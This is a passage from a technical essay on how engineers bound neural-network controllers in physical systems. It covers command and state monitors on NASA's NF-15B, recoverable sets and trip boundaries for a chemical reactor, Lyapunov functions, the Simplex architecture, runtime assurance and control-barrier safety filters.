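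A monitor on the commands can react before the equipment has moved. If the reactor's network changes its valve command from 30 to 100 per cent open, the monitor can detect this within a second, many minutes before the temperature becomes alarming. But it is hard to tell whether a command is dangerous. Fully open is correct when the batch is cold, and 40 per cent may be too much with the wrong catalyst. Winther and Fredriksen point out that a monitor which treats the AI as a black box has to judge its outputs with a model of the system. That model has to be right, and it makes the monitor more complex. A command monitor also misses dangers that involve no bad command, such as a valve that sticks open. Simple caps on the size of a command or its rate of change avoid most of the complexity, but they catch only crude errors.

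Signals from inside the network could in principle give the earliest warning, before the network issues a bad command. A confidence score estimates how likely the network's output is to be right, and a test for unfamiliar inputs compares the current readings with the training data. But both can miss the danger from the new catalyst. None of the network's eight measurements identifies the catalyst, so at the start of the batch all eight resemble the training data and the confidence score may be high, yet the mixture overheats. An unusually cold morning could also set off the alarm when nothing is wrong.

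If the shutdown depends on a signal such as the network's confidence score, the engineers must show that the score is low whenever the network is dangerously wrong. That is a claim about the network's learned behaviour, and the separate system was meant to avoid the need for such claims. The test also needs access to the network and must be checked again after every retraining.

Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, mention detecting unfamiliar data as an aid to evaluating an AI system during validation. This is a more modest and more convincing use. In service, an unfamiliar-input alarm could also return the reactor to its old temperature controller before the mixture gets hot. Winther and Fredriksen describe a similar arrangement. A monitor chooses between the AI and the existing control logic on every cycle, while a dedicated safety function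 stays in place behind both. Safety then does not depend on the monitor, which improves reliability by preventing unnecessary trips.

### Ladkin's objection to the model-plus-algorithm picture

There is disagreement about what an assessor would look for inside an AI controller. ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes AI capability as often combining a model, which holds information relevant to the task, with an algorithm, which uses that information to make inferences such as predictions. It adds that the algorithm usually contains little knowledge of the application's goals, so existing functional safety methods can often deal with it. If every AI controller were built this way, an assessor could concentrate on the model and treat the rest as ordinary software.

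Ladkin argues that adaptive control does not fit the structure in TR 5469, where an algorithm queries a model and produces a prediction. In adaptive control, a learned component adjusts the commands to the actuators and may keep changing itself during operation. It receives a picture of the vehicle and its surroundings but does not query that picture the way the algorithm queries its model, and it produces commands rather than a prediction. It also contains a neural network and all the system's information about its goals, and a wrong command from it can cause harm directly, so no harmless algorithm is left for conventional methods to handle.

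Ladkin calls the difference between a prediction and a command irreconcilable. This argument is a little weak because, as he acknowledges, TR 5469 gives prediction only as an example of an output. His point about the safety role is much stronger, because an assessor who took the learned controller for neutral software would overlook the component most likely to cause the accident.

The dispute matters less for a shutdown system that measures temperature, because a thermometer reading does not depend on how the network is divided up. Ladkin also says that safety functions for an adaptive controller must go between the controller and the actuators, and that they would presumably take their inputs from the controller's model of the vehicle and environment. This is too narrow as a general rule. The reactor's safety function has its own probe and acts on the valve's air supply. If it took the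 temperature from the controller's model instead, an error in that model could cause both the controller and the safety function to fail.

### The neural flight controller on NASA's NF-15B

NASA's experiments with a neural flight controller provide an unusually direct comparison between monitoring the equipment and monitoring the commands. The aircraft was the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15 fighter with canards, small movable surfaces ahead of the wing. Its neural network adjusted the flight controls in flight to try to restore good handling after damage. Engineers simulated the damage during flights by freezing one stabilator, a movable tail surface, or by changing how the canards responded.

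*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes how the team guarded against bad commands from the network. The network ran on a single computer without a back-up, so a fault there could send a bad command straight to the flight computers. According to a NASA presentation by Bosworth, the adaptive algorithm was Class B software on its own processor, while the control laws ran in a Class A system with four redundant channels. The safety monitors ran in the redundant flight computers.

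The worst failure the team considered was a hardover, in which the network commands a control surface to move rapidly and hold its new position. The pilots also required that the jolt from disengaging the network change the acceleration by no more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways from trimmed flight.

The first monitor checked a behaviour vector with well over a dozen entries describing the state of the aircraft: angle of attack, sideslip, pitch and bank angles, rotation rates about all three axes, acceleration, speed, altitude and the positions of the pilot's controls. Each entry had an upper and a lower limit. Angle of attack, for instance, had to stay between −4 and 12 degrees, and altitude between 15,000 and 35,000 feet. If any value left its range, the aircraft returned to its conventional control laws.

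Larson and colleagues judged the monitor's response unacceptable in two simulated hardovers. In the pitch-up hardover, the monitor measured the right quantity but acted too late. It disengaged the network at 6 g, and the aircraft's momentum carried the acceleration on to about 10.5 g. In the roll hardover, the aircraft's behaviour was dangerous, but neither the sideways acceleration nor any other quantity in the vector reached its limit, so the monitor did not trip.

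Winther and Fredriksen list three claims that engineers must support when a monitor hands control to older logic and no separate safety function backs it up. The monitor must detect the excursion and transfer control before the system becomes unsafe, the older logic must be able to keep the system safe from that point, and neither the AI nor the monitor may cause that logic to fail. The NF-15B's first monitor did not meet the first claim.

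The team therefore added a second monitor, the floating limiter, which checked the network's commands. It placed a moving window around each command. Inside the window, the command could change as fast as the actuators allowed. The window continually drifted towards being centred on the command, but much more slowly than the network could move. A command that kept going in one direction would therefore reach the edge of the window, and the limiter would then hold it to the window's drift rate. A timer then started, and the network received a signal to stop learning. If the command stayed at the edge for 0.10 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the limiter disengaged the network. Fixed outer limits also triggered a disengagement.

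With the floating limiter, the simulated hardovers peaked at about 2.3 g. In another simulation, where the canards' response was altered and a hardover followed ten seconds later, the peak was about 2.5 g, compared with 11 g without the limiter. The loads on the forward fuselage stayed well below 80 per cent of the design limit with the limiter, but exceeded 200 per cent without it.

These results come from simulation, so their value depends on the simulator's accuracy. The simulator closely reproduced recorded flight data for a jammed stabilator. This is encouraging, but a stabilator jammed at its normal position is a gentler event than a hardover.

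The limiter also caused problems. Pilots could not pull the stick back faster than the window drifted, and in a few simulations with the most severe damage, the limiter disengaged the network almost as soon as it was switched on. The engineers had to use narrow limits at first, wider ones for three seconds after the simulated damage, and then a third set.

Monitoring commands is not generally better than monitoring state. It helped here because the aircraft responded so quickly, and carried so much momentum, that by the time its state looked dangerous, intervention came late. Winther and Fredriksen identify the speed at which a system can change state as the key question for this kind of switching, and a tank of warm liquid changes state far more slowly than an aircraft. The limiter also didn't have to judge whether a command was correct, because the failure it guarded against was fast and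 persistent. It deliberately let slow changes through. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues explain in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that the moving window allowed the network to make large, slow corrections to rebalance a damaged aircraft. A slow error could also get through until it met an outer limit or pushed the aircraft's state out of range. The two monitors were complementary, and the team kept both.

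### What the NF-15B's instruments did not show

Neither monitor tracked the load on the structure. With a stabilator frozen, the remaining surfaces took up unusual combinations of positions, which could strain one part of the airframe even in a gentle manoeuvre. Bomben and colleagues tried to use an existing computer model as an onboard safety monitor. It predicted 45 component loads at 20 places from the aircraft's motion and control inputs, but it needed more memory than the flight control processor had. They later concluded that the model and its inputs were not accurate enough anyway, and every correction to the model would have meant changing and retesting the flight software.

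Instead, they restricted the flights to conditions where the predicted worst load stayed within 70 per cent of the design limit, and used the model on the ground. This is a sensible response when the vector cannot cover a hazard, because if no one can measure how close the equipment is to danger, it has to be kept well away by some other means.

Loss of stability was harder still to detect. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* measures it by the phase margin, which is roughly how much extra delay a control loop can tolerate before its corrections turn into a growing oscillation. With the network off, the margin fell from 47 degrees to 12 as the engineers made the canards more destabilising. An aircraft in steady flight may show the same angles and rates at either value. To measure the difference, a pilot moved the stick back and forth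 over a range of frequencies, and engineers analysed the recordings. The network improved the margins, but it kept changing during manoeuvres, so a margin measured at one moment might not have held a minute later.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, report that in flights with a frozen stabilator, the network generally improved the pitch response but introduced a tendency to pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's own corrections keep the aircraft rocking. In two of the three simulated damage cases, one of the two pilots rated sideways tracking 7 on a handling scale where ratings below 4 are good. The same pilot had rated fine tracking 2 without simulated damage.

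The network did not correct the oscillation because a dead zone stopped it from learning from small errors. The engineers had set the dead zone at 120 per cent of the errors they saw in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres, and the roll errors during the oscillation all fell inside it. This dead zone was part of the learning rule, but a safety monitor that checks only the size of a quantity can also miss a small, repeating swing, because the swing stays under every limit. To detect it, the behaviour vector needs a longer history, such as a count of how often the roll rate has changed direction in the last ten seconds.

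Here the network's internals were informative. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the recorded weights into a simplified model of the aircraft, changed them one at a time, and traced the odd roll response mainly to a single weight that fed roll commands into the pitch controls. But the pitch network had only seven weights, each attached to a named input, and they analysed it after the flight. Their result gives little reason to think that danger could be detected from the weights of a large network while the equipment is running.

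### A monitored estimator of battery charge

An electric car has to estimate how full its battery is, because no sensor measures the charge directly. If the estimate is too low, charging may continue after the battery is full, and an overcharged battery can heat up until it enters thermal runaway, a self-sustaining rise in temperature. Skoglund and colleagues studied a neural network that estimates the charge from voltage, current and temperature. They paired it with a simple monitor that reads voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate to prevent thermal runaway.

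They say that unless the monitor can intervene in every failure mode of the complex component, that component keeps some of the safety requirements. Their own monitor is meant to handle only some of the failure modes. An estimate can also stick at a plausible value, oscillate or be off by a constant amount, and the researchers make the AI estimator partly responsible for detecting such faults. The estimator's part of this work then needs evidence under ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles, as well as under the ordinary functional safety standard, so the safety argument for this design still has to cover the network.

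Their experiment shows how unpredictable the estimator's errors can be. A computer stores each input as 64 binary digits. The researchers held one digit at a time at 0 or 1 from the start of a discharge and compared the network's estimates with those from clean data. Faults in the voltage input caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. Forcing digits to 0 corrupted the temperature data most, yet those faults changed the estimates least. The effect also depended on the remaining charge. One fault in the voltage input had no noticeable effect until the charge fell below about 44 per cent.

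These tests covered only the estimator, and the researchers leave evaluation of the monitor to future work. The results strongly support having a monitor but don't show that this one works. Voltage is also an awkward signal for the monitor to use, because faults in the voltage input misled the network most and a shared sensor could mislead both.

The design might rely less on the network if the safety function responded to measurements of the battery instead of the network's estimate. For example, a separate circuit could disconnect the charger whenever any cell exceeded a voltage or temperature limit. A low estimate could still annoy the driver or waste capacity, but overcharging would show in the cell voltage whatever the network estimated. The circuit would not cover every battery hazard, since an internal short circuit can heat a cell with no charger attached.

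### When only learned perception can detect the hazard

The coverage condition is hardest to meet when the danger is something like a person in the path of a machine. A camera measures the brightness of a few million points, and no threshold on the brightness of any one point can show whether a person is there. A neural network can often recognise a person, but if its output becomes an entry in the behaviour vector, the safety system contains AI and its designers have to prove that the recognition works.

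Ladkin's terms help explain why this is a different kind of proof. He calls a domain precise to the extent that its questions have determinate answers in the real world, and vague to the extent that they do not. Whether the reactor's mixture is above 185 °C is a precise question, and that threshold can be checked with a test signal. Whether a partly hidden shape in poor light is a person is a much less precise question. Ladkin notes that a model of a vague domain can still be accurate, but its accuracy has to be established from experience and by comparison with expert judgement.

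Engineers can sometimes replace the difficult question with an easier one. A saw's safety system does not need to identify a person if a light curtain, a row of beams across the opening, stops the blade when anything interrupts it. This works equally well for hands, sleeves and people in unusual clothing. A plank will also stop the blade, so the designers accept spurious trips in exchange for simplicity.

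Winther and Fredriksen apply this reasoning to cars. They suggest that lidar, which measures distance with laser light, or radar could provide collision avoidance with simple rules, and that a cable in the road could keep a car in its lane. AI would then handle only comfort and efficiency. The cable is sound in principle but would require rebuilding the roads. The collision rule works well at low speed on a closed site, but on a public road, a car that braked hard for every object ahead would stop for drifting plastic bags and might be hit from behind. Winther and Fredriksen accept that AI is sometimes the only realistic option for autonomous driving, and that a designer who cannot provide the necessary assurance then has no realistic alternative.

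A learned system can detect an obstacle but fail to interpret it consistently enough to brake. In March 2018, an experimental Uber vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. According to Ladkin's account, the sensors had detected her, but the system's classification of her changed rapidly and kept resetting in the last five seconds. Uber had disabled the braking system that Volvo had fitted to the car, and its own system did not brake until a fraction of a second before the collision. A rule based on distance and closing speed would not have depended on classifying her. Whether it would have stopped the car in time depends on when she entered the car's path, and it would still have had to avoid braking for harmless objects on an ordinary drive.

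Even perfect recognition cannot always satisfy the condition. A car travelling at 15 metres a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs almost 19 metres to stop, not counting any delay. If a child steps out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead, the car could not have measured anything that showed the danger before the safe point. At 10 metres a second, the braking distance is a little over 8 metres, so the car can stop if it reacts almost at once. A lower speed limit beside parked vehicles therefore reduces this hazard more than a better camera would.

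## Where the trigger boundary goes

The engineers have to choose the temperature reading at which the heating valve closes. Closing it at 200 °C is too late, because the oil left in the jacket keeps heating the mixture. To find how much earlier the valve must close, engineers can calculate how the equipment behaves once the shutdown begins.

### Three nested sets

The safe region contains every value of the behaviour vector at which the equipment is not yet dangerous. The recoverable set lies inside it and contains the states from which starting the shutdown action immediately keeps the equipment in the safe region. The trigger boundary lies inside the recoverable set, because the AI controller's last command keeps acting on the equipment until the final valve or brake has moved.

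A state can be safe but already beyond recovery, as when the car is travelling at 15 metres a second with a child 10 metres ahead. At 10 metres a second the car could still stop, so the edge of the recoverable set depends on speed as well as position. If the trigger boundary were at the edge of the safe region, the system would brake only at the moment of impact. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) separates the two sets for the same reason, because the recoverable set allows for the inertia of the physical system and so gives the backup time to act.

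The further in the boundary lies, the more harmless excursions cause spurious trips. Engineers therefore want the largest set of states that they can prove is recoverable.

### A two-variable example

A small model of the reactor needs only the temperature *T*, in °C, and its rate of rise *r*, in °C per minute. Let *u* be the rate at which the heating would settle if the valve stayed where it is. Suppose the engineers calculate a worst case, with the hottest oil and the most reactive permitted mixture, in which *u* is 6 with the valve fully open and 0 with it closed. The jacket responds slowly, so *r* moves towards *u* with a time constant of two minutes:

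d*T*/d*t* = *r*  and  d*r*/d*t* = (*u* − *r*)/2

Once the valve closes, *u* is 0 and *r* dies away. Adding up the remaining heating gives a further rise of 2*r* degrees. The recoverable set is therefore every state with

*T* + 2*r* ≤ 200.

A mixture at 198 °C that is warming by 2 °C a minute is inside the safe region, but it will peak outside it, at 202 °C, even if the valve closes immediately. To keep the mixture inside the safe region, the valve must close by 196 °C when the mixture is warming by 2 °C a minute, and by 188 °C when it is warming by 6 °C a minute.

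The position of the trigger boundary depends on how fast the AI controller could drive the reactor towards the edge of this set. The quantity *T* + 2*r* changes at the rate *r* + (*u* − *r*) = *u*, so no command can raise it by more than 6 °C a minute. If the safety system takes *d* minutes to act, the boundary belongs at *T* + 2*r* = 200 − 6*d*. Checking the sensors once a second lowers the boundary by only 0.1 °C, but slow probes and valves lower it much more. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes the general form of this calculation as a common technique, which shrinks the recoverable set by a margin based on the fastest possible change of state and the length of a time step.

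If the logic unit measures only temperature, its threshold must be set for the fastest heating. That means a threshold below 188 °C, and 185 °C leaves 3 °C for delay and error. It will also trigger a shutdown when the mixture is warming by only half a degree a minute and could safely have gone higher. These early shutdowns hardly matter in a reactor whose normal batches stay below 170 °C, so a single threshold is the better choice here. Equipment that has to work close to its limits can justify the extra calculation.

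Plant engineers have their own terms for these edges. The safety limit is the value the process must not exceed. The analytical limit is the value at which the safety analysis assumes protection starts. That analysis normally includes the safety system's delays, so the analytical limit lies at or slightly inside the edge of the recoverable set. The trip setpoint is the value stored in the logic unit.

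| Boundary | Plant term | Reactor, temperature only |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the safe region | Safety limit | 200 °C |
| Edge of the recoverable set | Analytical limit | 188 °C, less an allowance for delay |
| Trigger boundary | Trip setpoint | 185 °C |

The model behind these numbers describes the vessel, the oil and the valve. It represents the neural network only by the range of commands that the valve can carry out. This is the technical basis for the claim that engineers can show the equipment is safe without showing that the controller is safe. The claim depends on the model's worst case being at least as bad as anything that happens in the vessel. If someone loads a catalyst outside the permitted range, the mixture may heat faster than 6 °C a minute or keep warming after the valve closes, and the true recoverable set is then smaller than the calculated one.

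### Computing backwards from the unsafe states

Few machines have a recoverable set that fits into one line of algebra. A computer can find it by working backwards from the danger:

1. Divide the possible combinations of *T* and *r* into small cells, and mark every cell above 200 °C as unsafe.
2. For each unmarked cell, calculate where the reactor will be half a minute later with the valve closed and every disturbance at its worst. Mark the cell if the reactor ends up in a marked one.
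3. Repeat the second step until a pass marks nothing new. The cells that remain unmarked form the recoverable set.
4. Work backwards once more from the edge of that set, this time with the valve fully open, for as long as the safety system takes to act. The cells that survive lie inside the trigger boundary.

For a mixture warming by 6 °C a minute, the first pass marks everything above about 197.3 °C and the second everything above 195.3 °C. After ten passes the edge is at 189 °C, and it settles at 188 °C, which matches the algebraic result.

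This method works for curved and lopsided sets and does not need linear equations. It needs a correct model and limits that the real disturbances stay within. The amount of computation rises steeply with the number of variables. With 100 values for each variable, two variables give 10,000 cells, four give 100 million and eight give 10<sup>16</sup>. The continuous version of the calculation solves a Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, which treats the protective action and the disturbance as opponents in a game. Solving it on a grid leads to the same steep rise in computation.

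Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, work forwards instead. They use a small wheeled robot that has to stay within one metre of a path. They take a block of states and calculate where the backup controller would take all of them together. If every trajectory stays within a metre of the path and ends in a region where the backup is provably stable, the whole block is recoverable. Otherwise they split the block in half and try again. At each step, the computer has to enclose a curved set of states in a simpler shape, which adds states that the robot could never reach. These additions build up until the calculation rejects blocks that are in fact recoverable. Small blocks and flexible, polynomial shapes keep the additions smaller.

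The robot has only two state variables, its distance from the path and its heading error, with the curvature of the path as a third quantity. Even so, checking one backup controller took about 100 minutes on a laptop. Engineers do this check once, in advance. In service, the robot's computer only looks up whether the predicted state is in the stored set. The whole decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average.

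Jäger and colleagues also store separate recoverable sets for different path curvatures. While driving, the robot uses the overlap of the sets that apply to the path ahead, which is larger than the overlap of all the sets. A chemical plant could do the same with one boundary per recipe, but the shutdown would then depend on someone having selected the right recipe.

### Level sets of a Lyapunov function

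Using a Lyapunov function needs much less computation than following trajectories. The function gives every state a number *V* that works like stored energy. *V* is zero at a resting point, positive everywhere else, and never increases while the shutdown action is in force, so if it starts below some value *c*, it stays below *c*. Engineers look for the largest *c* at which the whole level set (all states with *V* ≤ *c*) fits inside the safe region. Every state in that level set is recoverable.

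With its valve closed, the reactor comes to rest at room temperature, say 20 °C. Suppose that it loses heat in proportion to *z* = *T* − 20 and that, at 200 °C, this loss would settle at 0.9 °C a minute. The equations after a trip are then d*z*/d*t* = *r* and d*r*/d*t* = (−*z*/200 − *r*)/2. A suitable function is

*V* = *r*² + *z*²/400.

Differentiating *V* gives d*V*/d*t* = −*r*², which is never positive. At 200 °C with no further heating, *V* is 180²/400, or 81. The region *V* ≤ 81 is an ellipse that touches the safety limit but doesn't cross it.

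| Rate of rise (°C per minute) | Last recoverable temperature, computed backwards (°C) | Last temperature inside the ellipse (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 196 | 195 |
| 4 | 192 | 181 |
| 6 | 188 | 154 |

The ellipse is safe but stops batches too early. At the fastest heating rate, it would stop a batch at 154 °C, before the mixture had reached its normal working temperature. A computer can search for a better ellipse, but no ellipse can fill the set completely, because the set has a straight edge.

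For a linear model d*x*/d*t* = *Ax*, where *x* lists the variables, engineers usually write *V* = *x*<sup>T</sup>*Px* and solve the equation *A*<sup>T</sup>*P* + *PA* = −*Q* for the matrix *P*, where *Q* is any positive definite matrix. *P* has three unknown entries for two variables and 36 for eight, so the amount of computation grows slowly. For strongly nonlinear equipment, finding *V* is a research problem. According to Jäger and colleagues, the available extensions remain conservative and need complicated verification software. They also note that a single *V* for all operating conditions has to work under the worst of them, which shrinks the set further.

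Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, used a four-dimensional version of such an ellipse for a pendulum that a motorised arm balances upright. Their monitor computes *x*<sup>T</sup>*Px* in less than half a microsecond and treats states with values below 1 as recoverable. To test the boundary, they simulated many points on it while varying the model's parameters by 5 per cent. Every point proved recoverable, though they acknowledge that sampling gives no absolute guarantee. They also mention training a neural network to estimate the recoverable set and advise certifying that network first. Using one in a shutdown system seems unwise, because it puts a learned component back into the safety function.

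### The Simplex architecture and runtime assurance

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture, a control design built on recoverable sets, well before neural controllers became common. Sha described it in a 2001 paper on using simplicity to control complexity. Nesti and colleagues say it was originally meant for testing new, complex controllers on safety-critical equipment. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

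The architecture has a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, a simple safety controller whose recoverable set *R* the engineers know, and a decision module that chooses between them. In each control period, the decision module predicts the state *x*′ to which the high-performance command would lead, and applies this rule:

*u* = *u*<sub>AI</sub> if *x*′ is in *R*; otherwise *u* = *u*<sub>safe</sub>.

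Control returns to the high-performance controller only when the state is well inside *R*, which prevents the two controllers from alternating rapidly at the edge. For the pendulum, *x*<sup>T</sup>*Px* has to fall below 0.1.

The prediction matters because one bad command could carry the equipment out of *R* before the next check. Nesti and colleagues say that a guarantee requires it, but they left it out for the pendulum because computing time was short, their ellipse was much smaller than the true set, and the problem never arose in their experiments. That is reasonable for a laboratory pendulum but weaker as a safety argument, because it relies on how harsh this network's commands happened to be, which retraining could change. Moving the boundary inwards by the worst possible step, as in the reactor, gives the protection without predicting anything about the network.

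The reactor's shutdown system is a Simplex design with no automatic return. Its safety controller is very simple, "close the valve and keep it closed", which is an advantage. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a Simplex system is safe only if the safety controller and the decision module both run correctly, and that the original design protects the plant only from faults in the complex controller. Far less can go wrong with a spring that closes a valve than with a program that has to balance a pendulum every four milliseconds. Such a program's design also depends on its timing. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) calculates a separate backup for each sampling period, so that each can take over when the state leaves the normal operating region and before it crosses the outer safety boundary.

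Aviation has turned the same idea into a standard, under the name runtime assurance. ASTM International's F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), sets out an architectural framework that uses runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for a complex or unassured function. The function need not be AI, and can be commercial off-the-shelf technology whose maker did not follow traditional aerospace standards. The standard also covers requirements and best practices for determining the safe boundaries. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, discusses the thinking behind the revision, but the title it gives for the standard covers only unmanned aircraft, whereas the 2021 title covers aircraft systems in general.

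Engineers who use runtime assurance don't need a proof about the complex function, but they still have to show at design time that the monitor, the backup and the boundary are right. ASTM therefore sets design assurance requirements for the components of the runtime assurance system.

### A trip or a filter

When *T* + 2*r* reaches the boundary, the system trips, which takes control away from the AI controller and holds *u* = 0 until a person resets the system. A safety filter instead corrects individual commands and leaves the AI controller in charge. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines a safety filter as an automatic process that monitors proposed actions and modifies them when necessary to keep the system out of situations where failure may be unavoidable.

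The best-known kind uses a control barrier function *h*, which is positive inside the protected set and zero at its edge. In each control period the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

choose *u* to minimise (*u* − *u*<sub>AI</sub>)², subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*.

The constraint lets the equipment approach the edge, but more and more slowly as *h* gets smaller. For the reactor, a natural choice is *h* = 200 − *T* − 2*r*. Its rate of change is −*u*, so the constraint becomes a simple cap on the heating:

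*u* ≤ *α*(200 − *T* − 2*r*).

With *α* at 0.2 per minute, the cap is 2.8 °C a minute for a mixture at 182 °C that is warming by 2 °C a minute. If the network's command corresponds to 4 °C a minute, the filter reduces it to 2.8. At 194 °C and the same rate of rise, the cap is 0.4. At the edge of the recoverable set, the cap is zero and the valve must be closed. In a steady batch at 160 °C, the cap is 8, which is more than the valve can deliver, so the filter leaves the command unchanged.

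The more obvious choice, *h* = 200 − *T*, does not work because its rate of change, −*r*, does not depend on the current command, which leaves the filter nothing to correct. *SAFTER* (2026) states the standard filter for barriers whose first derivative contains the command. A filter therefore needs the recoverable set, as a trip does.

Filters work best where stopping is itself dangerous or expensive, as in an aircraft, and the controller's errors are frequent but small. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* reports a theoretical result that a learning controller behind a filter can still reach the best possible long-run performance if the filter permits enough actions. A trip is better where the equipment has a stable safe state and excursions are rare. An excursion then suggests that something is broken, and a person should look at it. With the wrong catalyst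 in the vessel, a filter might hold the reactor near its limit for hours while its corrections hid the network's error.

Filters also require more of the safety system, and Jäger and colleagues list several problems. The optimisation is easy when the command enters the equations linearly, but otherwise it is hard to guarantee a solution in time. When constraints conflict or the actuator is at its limit, there may be no solution. Near the edge, small fluctuations can switch the correction on and off so fast that actuators wear out.

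Some newer filters calculate at each step whether a backup controller could still bring the equipment to safety. *SAFTER* requires the predicted backup trajectory to stay safe throughout and end in a state from which the equipment can be kept safe, which greatly enlarges the problem the computer has to solve online. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review of three such methods, finds that they share the weakness of evaluating the AI's plan only through the backup manoeuvre. A car that could steer safely through a gap may have to hold back because its backup, emergency braking, would not work there. The reactor's trip has the same weakness, since it closes the valve at the boundary even if the network was about to close it.

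An engineer can use both a filter and a trip. The filter, with no safety claim, goes in the ordinary control system and can reduce the number of demands on the trip, which remains behind it in the safety system.

### Monitors in TR 5469 and in Adelard's report

Clause 10.2.3 of TR 5469, one of its control and mitigation measures, covers using a supervision function with constraints to keep a system's behaviour within safe limits. In ISO/IEC's contents list, the clause starts on page 33 and the next one on page 34, which is enough space for a principle but hardly enough for a method of calculating a boundary. The clause's title fits the design that Egawa and Mariani took from the 2022 draft, in which a supervisor restricts a network to a safe subset of its actions. That design is closer to a filter than to a trip. The preceding clause, on detection mechanisms for switching, is closer to Simplex.

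TR 5469 is more directly useful for classifying the reactor's network. Its usage level C covers AI that is not part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly. TR 5469 gives the example of an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, as the reactor's network does. The position of the trigger boundary also affects the demand rate, because a boundary closer to normal operation turns more of the network's errors into demands.

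Adelard go into more detail and describe three kinds of monitor for an AI system:

- Environment monitors check that the inputs stay within the range for which the developers designed the system.
- Health monitors look for signs of uncertainty inside the AI.
- Behaviour monitors check its outputs against fixed bounds.

They doubt that the first two can serve as a main defence, because confidence scores and detectors of unfamiliar data depend on the AI or its training data. Even a seemingly simple limit on the inputs, such as acceptable lighting for a camera image, may be hard to check automatically. Adelard warn against treating a confidence score as a probability.

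Adelard think a behaviour monitor may have to restrict AI that makes automated decisions to an operational envelope that engineers know is safe. A tighter envelope is easier to monitor but gives up more of the benefit of using AI. Adelard also define an effective region, where the supplier has evidence that the AI performs well. The envelope should lie inside both the safe region and the effective region, although the effective region may contain isolated inputs on which the AI fails. The system may recover without intervention if a disturbance pushes it out of the envelope but not out of the two larger regions. For the reactor, this supports letting the network operate without intervention between 170 °C and the trip at 185 °C.

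These regions do not account for time. Adelard say that a monitor needs to detect operation outside the safe region, but for equipment that takes minutes to respond, that is too late. They say elsewhere that the monitor should notice when the system is approaching a boundary and act to prevent the hazard. The recoverable set gives a way to measure "approaching". This omission matters most for fully autonomous systems, where Adelard expect that monitoring would have to be reactive because no one can tell in advance which sequences of actions are safe. A reactive monitor can still work if it reacts to the loss of recoverability instead of to the danger. Adelard list the requirements for monitoring autonomous AI as a subject for further research.

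Their report also describes physical constraints, such as a device that prevents a valve from opening beyond a certain flow. Such a constraint enlarges the recoverable set. If a mechanical stop in the reactor's heating valve kept *u* at or below 4 °C a minute, the last recoverable temperature for a temperature-only trip would rise from 188 to 192 °C, with no change to the logic unit.

### Learned controllers behind a boundary

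In simulations, a learned controller working alone can exceed a safety limit. *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (2025) includes a simulated stirred reactor that produces hydrogen and must stay below 480 kelvin, about 207 °C. A standard learning algorithm that began training from a poor starting point exceeded this limit in three of its ten test episodes.

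*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a barrier filter on a simulated cart that balances a pole. The learned controller was outside the protected set in 23 per cent of time steps without the filter and in none with it, while the performance score hardly changed (88.6 against 88.5). The paper also tested penalising violations during training, the method the developers of the invented reactor used to try to keep it cool. This barely helped, as the controller still broke the limit in about 22 per cent of steps, and its average score fell to 54. These figures are averages over only three training runs on a small textbook problem. The filter relies on a learned linear model of the cart, and across its test environments the paper treats that model's prediction error as the main indicator of how well the filter will work.

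Jäger and colleagues tested their boundary on a real robot, and their results show the effect an error in the model can have. They first ran 4,000 simulations using the same equations as the proof, reversing the main controller's steering for three seconds in each. Predicting one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough to keep the simulated robot within 0.98 metres of the path, just inside the one-metre limit.

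They then injected faults into the physical robot on circular tracks and varied how far ahead the decision module predicted. Predicting further ahead moves the trigger boundary inwards. The table totals their results for three arrangements of backup controllers on three track curvatures.

| Prediction ahead | Interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
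| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The prediction time that was sufficient in the first simulation let the real robot stray more than 11 metres. The proof was correct, but it assumed a robot without wheel slip or slow motors. All three violations at half a second came from the arrangement that could switch between two backup controllers, which was meant to give the main controller more freedom.

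Finally, the researchers put a neural network trained to imitate a human driver in charge and ran it three times on an outdoor track. Leaving out interventions at the start and finish, which they attribute to breaks in the path, the backup stepped in three times in all, for at most 1.05 seconds. The largest deviation was 0.41 metres and there were no violations. The network did well, but the runs were a weak test of the boundary because the network rarely came near it. The researchers had also set the prediction to 0.6 seconds, although 0.75 was the only setting that had prevented every violation in the fault tests.

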